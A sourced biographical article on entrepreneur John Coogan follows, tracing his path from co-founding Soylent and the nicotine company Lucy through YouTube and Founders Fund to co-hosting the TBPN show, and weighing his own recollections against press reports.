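# John Coogan: from Soylent co-founder to TBPN co-host

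## How did John Coogan come to co-found Soylent, and what did he do there?

John Coogan is an American entrepreneur and broadcaster who co-hosts TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a daily live show that OpenAI bought in April 2026. Before TBPN, he co-founded the meal-replacement maker Soylent and the nicotine company Lucy, and made video essays for YouTube.

Most of the detail about Coogan's early career comes from Coogan himself, chiefly from two long podcast interviews. Things Have Changed recorded *The Biggest Crowdfunded Food Product Ever* in 2020, and DTC Pod's *$100M+ Businesses in Controversial Industries* dates from his later time at the investment firm Founders Fund. A good part of what he says can be checked against press reports from 2012 to 2014 and the memories of two early colleagues.

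### Pasadena, Boston and a quiz app

Coogan grew up in Pasadena, California, and went to a school next door to Caltech that focused on science and technology. He then took an economics degree at Northeastern University in Boston, which the me.sh profile *John Coogan* also lists. He went on to intern at finance firms, including the hedge fund Citadel, and at a start-up in Cambridge. He told DTC Pod that he did better the smaller the company was. David Renteln, a school friend who later co-founded Lucy with him, was across the river at Harvard, and the two met for lunch to compare experiences. Friends who had graduated a year ahead of them told them that entry-level jobs in finance and consulting were terrible. Coogan and Renteln began reading the essays of Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator (YC).

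YC is a Silicon Valley programme that gives new companies a small investment and three months of coaching, ending in a "demo day" when they pitch to investors. It names its batches by season and year, so S12 means summer 2012. Coogan and Renteln got into Imagine K12, a closely related programme that took only education companies.

Their start-up was called Tryumph. According to Wan's *Imagine K12 Graduate Profiles* (2012), the pair first planned a platform for analysing data from educational games, then discovered that most such games recorded little comparable data. EdWeek Market Brief's *Imagine K12 Ed-Tech Startups Court Investors* instead describes the first idea as a service for recommending games. They dropped it for Drop Some Knowledge, an app in which two Facebook friends answered the same ten questions and compared results. They released the app only a few weeks before demo day,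 26 October 2012, and soon reported that 800 teachers were using it. Renteln gave the pitch, and Vander Ark's *Imagine K12 Demo Day* (2012) noted that they planned to earn money from advertisements. No investor backed them, and Coogan recalled on DTC Pod, "We utterly flop."

Coogan says that the whole venture ran on $17,000 and that he and Renteln quarreled over whether they could afford guacamole at Chipotle. The sum is plausible because Imagine K12's standard offer was $14,000 to $20,000 for 6% to 7% of a company (CNNMoney, 2014).

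Coogan often shortens this history to having been through Y Combinator. On DTC Pod he called Imagine K12 a spin-off that YC later merged in, which is nearly right. Ralston (2016), in *IK12 + YC*, described it as a separate accelerator, founded in 2011 with Graham's help, that joined YC in February 2016. According to the blurb for *How to Apply to YC and Start Your Startup With John Coogan*, a video from the venture firm Initialized, he went through YC "twice". That count refers to Soylent, in batch S12, and Lucy, in batch W18 (winter 2018). Both are listed in Zero G Talent's *John Coogan*, a profile built partly on YC's data. But Soylent did not yet exist in the summer of 2012. It inherited the S12 place from the wireless company of two future co-founders, Rob Rhinehart and Matt Cauble. As far as the dates show, Coogan spent 2012 at Imagine K12 and attended YC itself only with Lucy.

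### Two failed companies in one flat

Coogan met the other team because he needed a cheap room. During the Imagine K12 programme, he and Renteln found a spare room listed for roughly $1,000 a month in a house full of Y Combinator founders. The pool was green with algae and the toilets did not work, but they moved in from their car the same day.

The founders in the house were building Level RF, according to Helena's *Rob Rhinehart*. Cauble told the podcast Ten Years In The Making that he and Rhinehart had made a $600 radio to beam internet service to rural areas, particularly in Africa, and that YC admitted them largely because they brought a working device to the interview. Investors also liked the radio but could not see a business in it. After the two demo days, both groups lost members. Some of the engineers returned to Georgia Tech, and Renteln started a doctorate in biology at Caltech.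 Coogan, Rhinehart and Cauble kept going in a cramped flat in San Francisco's Tenderloin district, where Coogan slept in the living room. They covered a wall with sticky notes and built an idea every week or two, with Cauble working on the user interfaces and Coogan on the servers and databases.

*The End of Food* (Widdicombe, 2014), a New Yorker feature and the best-known account of that winter, describes all three flatmates as having worked on the failed cell-tower project. The Los Angeles Business Journal and Coogan himself instead say that he and Renteln had been working in educational technology.

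Widdicombe reported that the team had received $170,000 from YC and had $70,000 left. Coogan remembers having about $50,000, with the three of them spending some $2,000 a month in total. He calls this the real brush with death, though at that rate the money would have lasted about two years. From the way he tells it, he worried more that nothing they built attracted users and that they had no jobs lined up.

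Rent was already paid, so food was the cost they could still cut. Rhinehart, who had studied electrical engineering, listed 35 nutrients a person needs to survive, ordered them mostly as powders and pills, mixed them with water and lived on the mixture for a month. In February 2013 he published a blog post, "How I Stopped Eating Food", reporting that his monthly food bill had dropped from $470 to $50 and that he felt wonderful. The post went to the top of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers.

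Rhinehart's flatmates had not been impressed and kept shopping at Costco. Coogan asked him why he was bothering with a diet when investors cared only about their code, and admitted on DTC Pod that he had thought it "a silly project" until he heard the name. It recalled *Soylent Green*, a 1973 film in which a mass-produced food turns out to be made of human flesh. Coogan reasoned that a cannibalism joke on a food label would start arguments everywhere, and decided they had to sell it. Cauble's early doubts were about flavour, because the first version was heavy with fish oil and so horrible that he assumed nobody would buy it.

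Accounts differ on where and when the name originated. Rhinehart told Widdicombe that he took it from *Make Room! Make Room!*, the 1966 novel behind the film. In the novel, soylent is made of soy and lentils. Cauble recalls the flatmates watching the film and laughing, and thinks the name was already in the first blog post. Coogan says the name came after the rush of interest, but if Cauble is right, it was public before then.

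There is little dispute about that rush. Around 10,000 people left their email addresses and filled in a long questionnaire about their health and diet. The group's most popular earlier app had reached perhaps 500 users. Renteln rejoined his friends, which gave the company its four founders.

### The first production run

The founders turned to crowdfunding to pay for the first production run with advance orders from the public. Kickstarter, the largest crowdfunding site, rejected them; Coogan says it did not accept food projects then. They instead used Crowdhoster, a tool from the smaller company Crowdtilt, setting a goal of $100,000 and charging $65 for a week's supply.

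Coogan remembers the campaign taking $200,000 of orders in the first hour, but reports from the time suggest that reaching that sum probably took several hours. Rhinehart's figure in the New Yorker was $100,000 in two hours, and Boulder Weekly's *Cheating Mother Nature* printed the same one. Gawker's *We Drank Soylent, The Weird Food of The Future*, whose writer met Rhinehart the day after the launch, reported that the campaign had passed $200,000 "in a matter of hours".

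Published totals for the crowdfunding range from $750,000 to more than $3 million, mostly because reporters took them at different dates. Food Dive reported that the original campaign raised $797,223 from 6,471 people. Soylent kept taking orders afterwards, and later in 2013 Crowdfund Insider's *Soylent Rocks Funding Success on Crowdhoster, Raises Over $1 Million* counted more than 10,000 contributors. Hutchinson (2013), in *Soylent gets a $1.5 million infusion of venture capital*, put the total at $1.5 million by 21 October. The $3 million that Coogan quotes is Soylent's own count of advance orders from June 2013 to May 2014. It appears in an editor's note to NPR's *Soylent DIYers Sell Their Own Versions of the Powdered Food* (2014), added after the company asked for a correction.

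The founders began with powder because they could mix it in a kitchen and because a factory needs only a very large blender to make it, which Coogan priced at $100,000 to $1 million. A bottling line would have cost $20 million or more. When they needed a manufacturer, their only connection to the food business was through Renteln's younger brother, who belonged to a university fraternity with the son of a man who ran Muscle Milk, a protein-shake company. That connection led them to an adviser, and through him to a contract manufacturer, or co-packer, a factory that makes and packs goods for other companies' brands.

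The founders made what Coogan calls a rookie mistake when they told the factory they had $3 million of orders and asked whether it could fill them for that amount. The factory quoted $2.9 million, which left about three cents of each dollar for postage, wages and everything else. Soylent's retail price was on its website, so the factory could work out how much the company had to spend. In hindsight, Coogan advises getting quotes from ten factories, locking in the lowest, and only then revealing the selling price. The founders accepted the poor margin because they expected customers to subscribe and expected to move to bigger factories later.

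At $65 a week, $3 million in orders would cover about 46,000 weeks of food, which fits the 50,000 units that Coogan vaguely remembers. But orders stood at only $1.5 million in October 2013, when *Food substitute Soylent secures $1.5 million in seed funding* (O'Halloran, 2013) reported a launch planned for that December. The founders had presumably been talking to factories well before orders reached $3 million. Coogan's account is the only evidence for the quote, and he may have added the final total to his memory of an earlier conversation.

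They had promised delivery in three months, but it took most of a year. One customer told NPR that his first official package came in April 2014. Widdicombe wrote in the 12 May issue that the first 30,000 units had just gone out, with about 25,000 backers to supply. Hutchinson attributed some of the delay to the volume of orders. In the meantime, customers sent tens of thousands of emails asking where their food was.

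### Chief technology officer of a food company

Coogan handled much of that queue. He wrote scripts to decide who got what and to catch people who had ordered twice, some of whom wanted to resell the product. He told Things Have Changed that, as chief technology officer (CTO), he ran a team of designers, software engineers and database engineers who built the online shop and kept it running when a television appearance or magazine article brought a surge of visitors. He did not design the food. He said a CTO at a company as large as Pepsi manages networks and inventory software.

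Julio Miles, the fifth person on the early team, supports this division of labour. He recalled in The Dieline's *The Fascinating Start to Future Food Brand Soylent* that everyone's roles overlapped, but that Rhinehart and Renteln mainly developed the product and Cauble ran operations. He used the word "heroically" to describe Coogan's contribution. But Cauble says he also took over product development once interviews were taking up Rhinehart's days.

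In January 2016 Coogan argued for having engineers in charge, telling Software Engineering Daily's *Soylent Engineering with John Coogan* (2016) that the founders wanted to take technology seriously from the start and "have that be our competitive advantage as we grow and scale". The interviewer also asked how Soylent had told novelty orders from true demand, a real problem because many people bought the product as a joke or a dare. Soylent's software approach was clearest in how it updated the recipe. It shipped version 1.0 in the spring of 2014 and then 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 over the summer, changing the formula roughly every month.

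The founders also published the formula and encouraged a programmer to build a site for home-made variants, where Widdicombe found more than 1,400 recipes. In 2020 Coogan still described that openness as the company's ethos and hoped it would last. On DTC Pod he said it was "really stupid" not to defend the product against imitators, since rivals had copied the drink and in some cases changed one letter of the name.

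### "You literally can't lose"

Soylent bought no advertising for years, according to Coogan. It got attention instead from Rhinehart, who wrote provocatively and readily gave on-camera interviews, and from its name. Older readers kept commenting that "Soylent Green is people", and Facebook ranked posts higher when they drew comments.

Much of the coverage was hostile, and some of it raised serious objections. A critic in Boulder Weekly said he could not see the science and suspected that people with no training in nutrition were trying to make quick money. Doctors told Widdicombe that a person could survive on Soylent, but Walter Willett, who chaired the nutrition department at Harvard's school of public health, thought it "a little bit presumptuous" to assume that scientists know everything an optimal diet contains, especially the plant compounds. Coogan has conceded the inexperience and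 said he felt like an impostor. In the company's defence, he says it used its early money to hire people with more expertise, including a former head of Muscle Milk and a nutrition specialist from Columbia University.

Coogan is cheerful about the commercial effect of bad press. He says the New Yorker feature, which he read as gentle mockery that the founders had earned, sold a million dollars of product in a day, and that a scornful New York Times piece still brought in about $100,000. Cauble puts the Times figure at $80,000 and draws the same conclusion: "You literally can't lose." Both men are quoting sales from memory, but they agree closely enough to make the effect believable. The sales show that ridicule drew buyers to a cheap novelty, but they don't answer Willett's objection.

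A Vice documentary crew filmed a rat running through a Soylent workspace. Coogan says the team made only small batches there for themselves and friends, not product for customers. But Cauble describes a rented warehouse in Oakland where they mixed powder and mailed it every week to a test group of about 300 paying people. If both are describing the same building, the people Coogan calls friends included paying customers.

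### Growth, departure and sale

In October 2013, Soylent raised a seed round, its first substantial outside investment, of $1.5 million from backers including the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lerer Ventures (Y Combinator, *Soylent (YC S12) raises $1.5M from Andreessen Horowitz and Lerer Ventures*, 2013). Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, also invested that year. Cauble puts revenue at about $30 million in the third or fourth year, all from online sales. Coogan helped build a company of 50 people, according to LittleSis, a database of business and political connections.

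An ingredient made from algae upset some customers' stomachs, and Soylent publicly blamed its supplier. Coogan claims the founders' decision wiped $100 million off the supplier's market value.

By 2016 the founders disagreed about the company's purpose. They had talked about new protein sources and dropping food from drones, but Cauble wanted to focus on one food business and reach $100 million in revenue before doing anything else. He says the disagreement divided the founders, and that he was the first to leave, in 2016, with the others gradually leaving over the next eighteen months. Coogan doesn't mention a disagreement in his account. He says online demand was limited, so the company raised money from Google's venture arm and hired experienced executives to get the drink into shops. He stepped down as CTO in 2017, and said in Nosh's *Taste Radio Ep. 82* that founders should think about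 how to "manage ourselves out of a job". Both accounts can be true, since slowing growth is a common reason for founders to disagree and to hire managers.

Soylent went on without its founders in charge. Demir Vangelov, who became chief executive in February 2020, later said that it would have run out of cash without drastic changes. On 22 February 2023 Starco Brands (2023), a listed consumer-goods company, announced that it had bought Soylent and would run it as a separate unit under Vangelov. Investors had put $72.5 million into Soylent, and its shareholders received Starco shares instead of cash, according to AgFunderNews' *Soylent acquired by Starco Brands*. Vangelov said the business was profitable but had missed its target of reaching a sales rate of $100 million a year by the end of 2022. By comparison, the title of Coogan's DTC Pod interview counts Soylent among "$100M+ businesses".

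## What did he do between Soylent and TBPN?

Coogan's next three lines of work overlapped. He says he started the nicotine company Lucy in 2016, while he was still Soylent's chief technology officer. He began making YouTube videos during the pandemic lockdown, and they got him a job at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, in early 2023.

### A lighter box

Coogan and Renteln chose their second product largely based on what had gone wrong with Soylent. Coogan told DTC Pod that a box of Soylent weighed about ten pounds and cost around $10 to ship, roughly a third of its $30 price. Nicotine gum worth $30 or $40 weighs less than a pound. Soylent had also been easy to copy, so the founders wanted an industry where regulation would hold back imitators. Nicotine had been a business where anyone could mix up a product and sell it, but it was becoming more like biotech, and Coogan says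 2016 was the last year a start-up could enter. That August, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended its tobacco rules to many more nicotine products, though it let products already on sale stay on the market while their makers applied for permission.

Lucy Goods' own account, *Lucy Closes $10 Million in Series A Funding* (2020), traced the idea to Renteln's promise to his wife that he would quit smoking, and to the founders' feeling that existing products were too clinical. This explains why Renteln wanted a better gum, and it is compatible with the other account, which explains why he and Coogan thought it would make a good business. The third founder, Samy Hamdouche, has a doctorate in biophysics and biochemistry from Caltech and had been Soylent's head of research. Julio Miles also came from Soylent, according to *Lucy Goods*, a company profile on the recruitment site Wellfound.

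In February 2020, two years after its Y Combinator batch, Lucy announced a $10 million Series A, usually a start-up's first large round from venture firms. RRE Ventures led the round, and earlier investors Greycroft and Y Combinator invested again. Another backer, Vice Ventures, said it was looking for partners in "important and often controversial spaces". Renteln, the chief executive, planned to spend the money on new products and on selling in more shops.

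Lucy's first product was a gum in cinnamon, fruit and mint flavours. Renteln said in *With cinnamon, fruit and mint-flavored nicotine gum* (2020) that the company had improved the gum's taste and texture and made it release nicotine faster. Coogan used to buy Nicorette's six-milligram gum from Australia on eBay because the brand did not sell that strength in the United States. Lucy now makes its own six-milligram gum.

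Lucy later released a lozenge. Coogan says it has FDA approval as an aid to quitting smoking, so Lucy can advertise it as one. The gum is legally a tobacco product, so Lucy can say that it tastes good but not that it helps people quit.

Lucy then moved into nicotine pouches, tobacco-free sachets that users place under the lip. The best-known brand is Zyn, which Coogan says Swedish Match launched in 2014. He found that Zyn and its rivals dried out his mouth. Lucy responded with Breakers, a pouch containing a liquid capsule that moistens it and releases more flavour.

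Coogan has worked on Lucy's technology and marketing. He says the company sells mostly online but has worked hard to get into shops, where Zyn had a head start because Swedish Match already supplied tens of thousands of them. Lucy advertised on podcasts with coupon codes meant for individual customers, but some shopkeepers who heard the ads decided to stock the product. Wellfound listed Coogan as co-founder and chief marketing officer in November 2024. It is unclear whether he still holds the marketing post in 2026.

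### The dispute over nicotine

Lucy's case rests on harm reduction, the idea that people who will not give up a risky habit should have a safer version of it. Smokers want nicotine, but most of the damage comes from inhaling smoke from burning tobacco. The company's Y Combinator listing, copied in Altss' *Lucy Goods, Inc*, called harm reduction "a better strategy around nicotine delivery than abstinence or prohibition". Coogan says more bluntly that Nicorette is not killing people.

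The FDA accepts part of this. In July 2026 it said that smokers who switch completely to authorised pouches may reduce their exposure to many of the harmful chemicals in cigarettes. It also said that no tobacco product is safe, that quitting them all is best, and that non-users should not start. Its statement about switching covered only pouches it had reviewed and authorised, so Lucy cannot automatically apply it to its own.

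Critics worry mostly about people who don't smoke. Kim (2026) reported in *Nicotine pouches can be marketed as 'lower risk' than cigarettes* that public health experts agree pouches can help current smokers but fear young people will become addicted. A health advocate quoted in CBS News' *As FDA approves new marketing for nicotine pouches, some doctors sound alarms* (2026) called them a "profound risk" for the young. Lucy faced a similar objection early on, when the headline of the 2020 article about its flavoured gum raised the question of whether the company was "the next Juul", a reference to the e-cigarette maker widely blamed for teenage vaping.

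The company replies that its products are for adults who already use tobacco. Lucy's *Our Mission* states that the company aims to reduce tobacco-related harm to zero. Willie McKinney, a toxicologist who advises Lucy on regulation, said in a company announcement (Lucy Goods, 2021) that its data showed the product was a significantly better alternative for adult tobacco users. He was speaking for the applicant, but his claim is plausible for a smoker who switches completely.

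It doesn't address customers who never smoked, who now seem to make up some of the market. STAT's *Nicotine makes surprise comeback as a wellness productivity tool* described companies and influencers promoting nicotine for its supposed benefits to health and concentration, and found Lucy pouches in vending machines at the software company Palantir. A programmer who has never smoked and starts using pouches to concentrate risks addiction without the benefit of giving up cigarettes. Coogan readily says that nicotine is very addictive, but he also describes it as an enjoyable stimulant, similar in some ways to caffeine. His comment on DTC Pod that Juul "did a great job of marketing and branding the product" is likely to trouble people who worry about Juul's effect on teenagers.

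### Waiting for the FDA

US law treats products with nicotine from any source as tobacco products, even if they contain no tobacco. Before selling a new one, a company must file a premarket tobacco product application and receive premarket authorisation from the FDA. Under the test in the FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders*, allowing the product must be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency weighs the risks and benefits for the whole population, which in practice means comparing the benefit to smokers who would switch with the harm to people who would otherwise not have used nicotine.

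Coogan describes the applications as massive. They cover the ingredients and where they come from, what happens when people use the product, and the company's sales. For a protein shake, he said, the FDA checks that the ingredients are safe and does not ask "does it get you jacked?"

Lucy filed its first applications in 2020, for products made with nicotine extracted from tobacco, and said the FDA accepted them for scientific review the same year. They were still under review in May 2022, when Tobacco Reporter's *Lucy Submits PMTAs for Modern Oral Products* (2022) reported a second round of applications for 42 products. These products, which included the capsule pouches, were made with chemically identical nicotine that does not come from tobacco.

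In January 2023 Lucy's lawyers filed a citizen petition, a formal request for the FDA to take or refrain from an action, along with a request for a stay, which would put an action on hold. The stay request suggests that Lucy was trying to stop or delay a decision it disliked. On 31 December 2025 Nelson (2025), an official in the FDA's tobacco centre, closed the petition and denied the stay, but the reasons are blacked out in the public copy of the letter. FDA's *Tobacco Products-Related Citizen Petitions* lists the petition's subject only as confidential business information. These records don't show which products were involved or whether any application failed.

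Lucy's products stayed on sale in the meantime. In October 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to a distributor, Ultimate Product Distributors, for selling Lucy Brisk 4mg pouches without authorisation, according to Global Key Solutions' *FDA WARNING_LETTER* (2025). The agency had meanwhile begun a faster review programme for pouches. Lucy was not among the first companies included, which were Philip Morris International, Altria, Reynolds American and Turning Point Brands, according to *FDA fast-tracks nicotine pouch reviews*.

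A policy that the FDA (2026) issued on 8 May may give Lucy some protection. The agency said it would not prioritise action against unauthorised e-cigarettes and pouches whose applications it had accepted and filed and was still considering. National Law Review argued that applications from before 4 November 2021 do not appear to qualify, which would rule out Lucy's first round. The 2022 applications could qualify if the FDA accepted and filed them. But the policy doesn't mention gum, and it leaves the FDA free to act against products with high nicotine content, which could be a problem for Lucy because it competes on strength. The FDA promised a public list of covered products, but it is not clear whether Lucy is on it.

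The policy may not last. Anti-tobacco groups, a paediatrician and a parent sued on 14 July to overturn it, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Advocacy Groups Sue FDA Over May 2026 Enforcement Guidance* (2026).

*FDA Recognizes Nicotine Harm Reduction as Brussels Questions Science* (2026), an article on Pouchforum, a site that favours nicotine pouches, reports that the FDA had authorised 67 pouches by 30 October 2026. At least 65 of them belong to other companies, so Lucy probably has none. Coogan had hoped that approval would make Lucy one of the only companies able to sell a new kind of gum or pouch. He was right that regulation would keep newcomers out, but the big tobacco companies had the money to wait and got through the process first. Even Juul won permission for its JUUL2 products in August.

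### Sunday videos

Coogan's YouTube channel began as a hobby. He told the health-data company Terra that the lockdown gave him his first free weekends in ten years (*From Building Startups in Silicon Valley to Creating a Viral YouTube Channel*, 2023). On a Sunday morning he would choose an idea, research it, write for a few hours, record for thirty minutes and edit for another couple of hours. He did everything himself, including the motion graphics. For about the first year, each video got around a hundred views. Some answered friends' questions, such as a six-part series for a friend who was raising money for a start-up.

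Coogan's videos were narrated essays with music and graphics, often about twenty minutes long. One of the better known covered the history of Silicon Valley, which he compared to a rainforest because so many things had grown up together there: Stanford and Berkeley, decades of military and government money, chip makers, and eventually venture capital. He thought television dramas and news articles missed this longer history. He also saw an opening for videos about successful companies, because other channels were drawing viewers with failures such as the blood-testing company Theranos and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

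Another essay profiled Markus Villig, the founder of the ride-hailing company Bolt. Coogan called it *Europe's Youngest Billionaire* and left Bolt out of the title because few people had heard of it, though its logo was in the thumbnail. His main lesson from YouTube was that a specialised story needs a title almost anyone would click on. YouTube's recommendations then depended on how many people clicked and how many watched to the end. He said sharing the videos on Twitter was "useless" because the site gave links to other sites less prominence, and because hardly anyone wants to start a long documentary while waiting in line for a sandwich.

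The channel had about 32,000 subscribers in January 2022, 257,000 in February 2023 and more than 430,000 by July 2024. Growth had slowed from roughly 17,000 new subscribers a month to about 10,000, likely in part because Coogan was publishing less often. He told Terra that his videos had become longer and slower to make, and he wanted to get back to one a week. The daily live show he started next needed far less preparation per episode.

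Coogan also found the channel useful for Lucy. Once he had a large audience, other creators were willing to meet him, including some who made videos about health or nicotine and could promote Lucy's products. Potential partners and employees could look him up and see that he was, as he put it, "a real person".

### In residence at Founders Fund

Coogan had known people at Founders Fund for years. He had pitched to Thiel and his colleagues, who never invested, and had appeared on the firm's podcast and at one of its conferences. When the firm wanted to try something new with video, it approached him, and he joined as an entrepreneur in residence, a title investment firms usually give to founders looking for their next project. He probably started in early 2023, since he told Terra in an interview published that June that it had "only been a couple of months".

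Coogan's job at Founders Fund was mostly to make films. He was to build a YouTube channel, cover companies the firm had invested in and help its brand team. He concentrated on defence, which he admitted he didn't know much about, and made videos about Anduril, a weapons maker that began inside the firm. He also wanted to tell the story of the firm's early support for Palantir and the rocket company SpaceX. On DTC Pod he described touring a company's factory with its chief executive, interviewing the staff and editing the footage into a film that looked expensive. The film would help the company hire people and perhaps find customers.

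The defence work was promotion, and Coogan openly called it "definitely a big branding project". Unlike when he made his earlier essays, he now had a post at a firm that stood to gain if viewers liked what they saw. He still seems to have believed in the companies, and told Terra that their work was impressive and important. Neither he nor the firm appears to have announced when the post ended.

Coogan also invested his own money in very young companies as an angel investor. He told Terra that he liked doing it but wasn't sure where it would lead. He didn't name the companies, and no reliable source seems to have published a list. Asked whether he would become a full-time investor, he said he had joined Founders Fund partly to find out. He was more definite about wanting to start another business, if he could find one that suited his skills and the audience he had built.

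## How did TBPN begin, and how did it grow?

Coogan's next business was with Jordi Hays, an entrepreneur about seven years younger. *What's behind the TBPN tech biz talk show* (Roush, 2026) quotes a Fast Company profile as saying that Hays started a YouTube advertising network in college. This was presumably Branded Native, which sold advertising on YouTube channels and podcasts. Hays and his wife, Sarah Chase Hays, then co-founded Party Round, a tool that start-ups used to raise money. They later renamed it Capital and sold it to Rho, a financial technology company, in August 2023.

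### An energy drink for office workers

Coogan and Hays met in 2023 through Will Manidis, the founder of a health-care start-up. The fullest account of what followed is *O Tech Bros, Where Art Thou?*, a Vanity Fair profile by Black (2026), who visited their studio and relied largely on what they told her. The two bonded over their love of capitalism and soon began trading business ideas. One was what Hays called "an energy drink purpose-built for white-collar workers". They dropped it when they pictured themselves shaking hands with regional directors at drinks-industry trade shows in Las Vegas.

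A talk show made better use of what they already knew. Hays understood advertising, and Coogan could make videos but was frustrated by the hours of preparation each YouTube essay took. They wanted the show to feel like a group chat among Silicon Valley insiders. Coogan gave a more practical reason in Television Academy's *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN* (2026), saying that they were both settled in Los Angeles and did not want to move to San Francisco and compete for software engineers.

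Coogan had started two companies that kept having to raise money from investors. He said on Newcomer Pod's *John Coogan on Selling TBPN to OpenAI* (2026) that they at first thought of the podcast as "a lifestyle business", one that supports its owners without having to grow fast. Their friend David Senra, also a podcaster, told them to treat the podcast as seriously as a start-up.

Hays came up with the original name, Technology Brothers, though he and Coogan are not related. He told Black that "tech bro" had become a slur and that he wanted to reclaim it. On air they played exaggerated versions of themselves as rich financiers, and they wore suits as a joke because people in technology wear T-shirts. Coogan was later glad to be wearing a suit when he interviewed Lisa Su, the head of the chip maker AMD, because he thought he would have looked unprofessional without it.

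### October 2024 or March 2025?

Dylan Abruscato, now TBPN's president, told Television Academy that the show began in October 2024 as a weekly podcast, recorded in a dark room at the Jonathan Club, a members' club in downtown Los Angeles. TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media* gives the same month. Episodes soon became more frequent. PodcastAI's *Technology Brothers* lists episode 23 on 17 December, with new ones appearing every two or three days.

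The show took its present name and form in March 2025. Black dates the name change to that month, and reviewers on Apple Podcasts were already calling the show TBPN on 4 March. Coogan liked the new initials because they sounded like those of ESPN, the sports network, or CNBC, the business news channel. He described TBPN as a single show with "the brand of a network".

Abruscato also believes that the daily three-hour live broadcasts began in March 2025. He didn't join until six months later, but TheWrap gives the same date. He says the show went from one day a week to three, then five, then went live, and finally added guests. The hosts wanted to broadcast live because news about artificial intelligence (AI) moved so fast that a recorded episode felt stale by the time they uploaded it.

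Coogan still worked at Founders Fund for roughly the first six months of TBPN. He recalls posting that he was leaving to work on the show full time, which would mean he left around April 2025.

### Printed posts

The show had no guests for its first few months. Coogan and Hays reacted to news articles and posts on X (formerly Twitter), and sometimes discussed one subject at length. An early episode of Technology Brothers, probably from November 2024 (Hays mentions the coming Thanksgiving), has a segment of about 71 minutes on who was getting rich from the weight-loss drug Ozempic. Coogan led it, working through an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on how the drug acts on the brain.

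Coogan told Newcomer Pod that they recorded "a couple hundred hours" without guests. The four December episodes with listed lengths average just under two hours, so at that rate the first 23 episodes would total about 45 hours. His figure is plausible only if they continued without guests well into 2025, when they were recording every weekday.

The hosts found their first audience among the followers of popular X accounts. In an early video, they printed out a post by @NetCapGirl, a popular anonymous account, and analysed it on camera. She shared the video, which reached about 100,000 new viewers, and the hosts then did the same with other popular accounts. Coogan called this "our first growth hack." Fast Company reported that the people whose posts they read out shared the result more often than not.

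The method also suited X better than links to Coogan's YouTube essays had. People could watch a clip about a post on X without leaving the site, and whoever the clip was about had a reason to share it. In *Breaking down the magic behind TBPN*, written after an interview with both hosts in November 2025, jdahl says that making a show for X first also meant less competition.

Coogan put a lot of work into how the show looked. He shot the first episode with three Sony cinema cameras and a large light behind the hosts, when many podcasts were still recording Zoom calls. The light stand was visible, so he edited it out, and later they wrapped an American flag around it. Abruscato thinks this polish helped the show grow because people scrolling past looked twice.

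### Three hours each weekday

TBPN runs from 11am to 2pm Pacific time. In the first hour, Coogan and Hays discuss the day's news and what people are saying on X. The second hour usually includes one or two prominent guests. Abruscato compares the third hour to a lightning round, in which founders, many of them new to the job, come on briefly to announce products or investments.

Guests have included Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen. Some of the most popular guests were much less prominent, such as Soham Parekh, an Indian software engineer who appeared after X users discovered that he was working for several start-ups at once. Booking well-known executives can take a lot of negotiation, but for a breaking story the team may just text someone a Zoom link.

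Coogan and Hays ring a gong when a guest announces a large investment. They introduced it as the "size gong" in the Ozempic episode, for a $100 million round at Radiant, which is developing small nuclear reactors. Coogan said he had got to know Radiant's founder in the previous couple of months. Hays said smaller deals could qualify too. By the summer of 2025 they had gone through two gongs, and a third, 36 inches across, looked small in their new Hollywood studio. Black watched them consider replacing it with an 80-inch gong for $40,000.

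Coogan also puts on a medieval helmet to "steel man" an unpopular view, or make the best case for it, and a tinfoil hat for conspiracy theories. He told Newcomer Pod that a discussion is boring if both hosts agree, and that the helmet lets one of them argue the other side without necessarily believing it.

The working day starts at about six. The Information reported that the hosts exercised at the Jonathan Club and then read printed copies of the Wall Street Journal in the sauna, and that Coogan produced a sweat-soaked front section as proof. After staff meetings, Coogan writes a newsletter on the day's news. He told jdahl that he never gets writer's block because he is only transcribing a conversation he has already had with Hays. Coogan focuses mostly on production, while Hays runs the commercial side.

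Coogan thinks the long hours give the hosts an advantage. "I run a marathon every day," he told Black. On Newcomer Pod he reasoned that someone who broadcasts for 20 hours a week gets 20 times as much practice as someone who broadcasts for one. Five three-hour shows come to 15 hours, which by his reasoning is still 15 times as much practice.

### Sponsors and revenue

The hosts read the advertisements themselves and work them into the conversation. Their main sponsor is Ramp, which sells financial software to businesses. Others have included Wander, which rents out expensive holiday homes, and Bezel, a marketplace for luxury watches. Like these companies' customers, TBPN's audience is small but rich.

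Coogan knew Ramp from Founders Fund, where he had made a documentary about it. He says he and Hays began reading Ramp advertisements before the company paid them, because they thought it was funny to be so keen on a sponsor. He then asked Ramp to cover more or less the whole cost of the show, and it agreed. In return, the hosts rented a yellow sports car for a promotional video, and Coogan read a Ramp advertisement just before Zuckerberg came on. When the interviewer asked whether he owned a lot of Ramp shares, he replied, "No, not really."

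Sponsors signed up for every episode for a year, so the show's income did not depend on each day's audience. The hosts also gave them marketing advice.

TBPN expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article from that September quoted in *Daily tech video podcast TBPN hires president* (Roush, 2025). It had just hired Abruscato, who had run partnerships at the live quiz app HQ Trivia, to help triple that revenue to $15 million in 2026. In July 2026, Newcomer Pod's interviewer asked Coogan whether TBPN had been on course for $30 million that year, and he said, "Something around there." All these figures are forecasts that came from the company or that Coogan accepted in conversation.

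The Journal also reported that TBPN was profitable and had no outside investors. Abruscato has said it never raised capital. Coogan was a little more guarded, saying that they "never did a round" but that he wasn't commenting on the full picture.

### A small audience by design

Abruscato was the tenth person TBPN hired, not counting the hosts, and the company had a staff of about eleven in the spring of 2026. In June he put the audience at around 70,000 viewers per episode across all platforms. That is modest for a show with such famous guests, but the hosts told jdahl that they made it for about 200,000 founders, investors and other people in technology. Hays said, "You can just count the billionaires that follow the show." Coogan told Black that they "just say AWS", while other shows would stop to explain that Amazon Web Services is Amazon's cloud computing business.

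On 31 July 2025 Coogan and Hays broadcast from the New York Stock Exchange on the day that Figma, a design software company run by their friend Dylan Field, went public. On 5 December the exchange announced an exclusive partnership that made it TBPN's New York home and gave the show access to its guests and events (NYSE, 2025). In January 2026 TBPN signed with the talent agency CAA.

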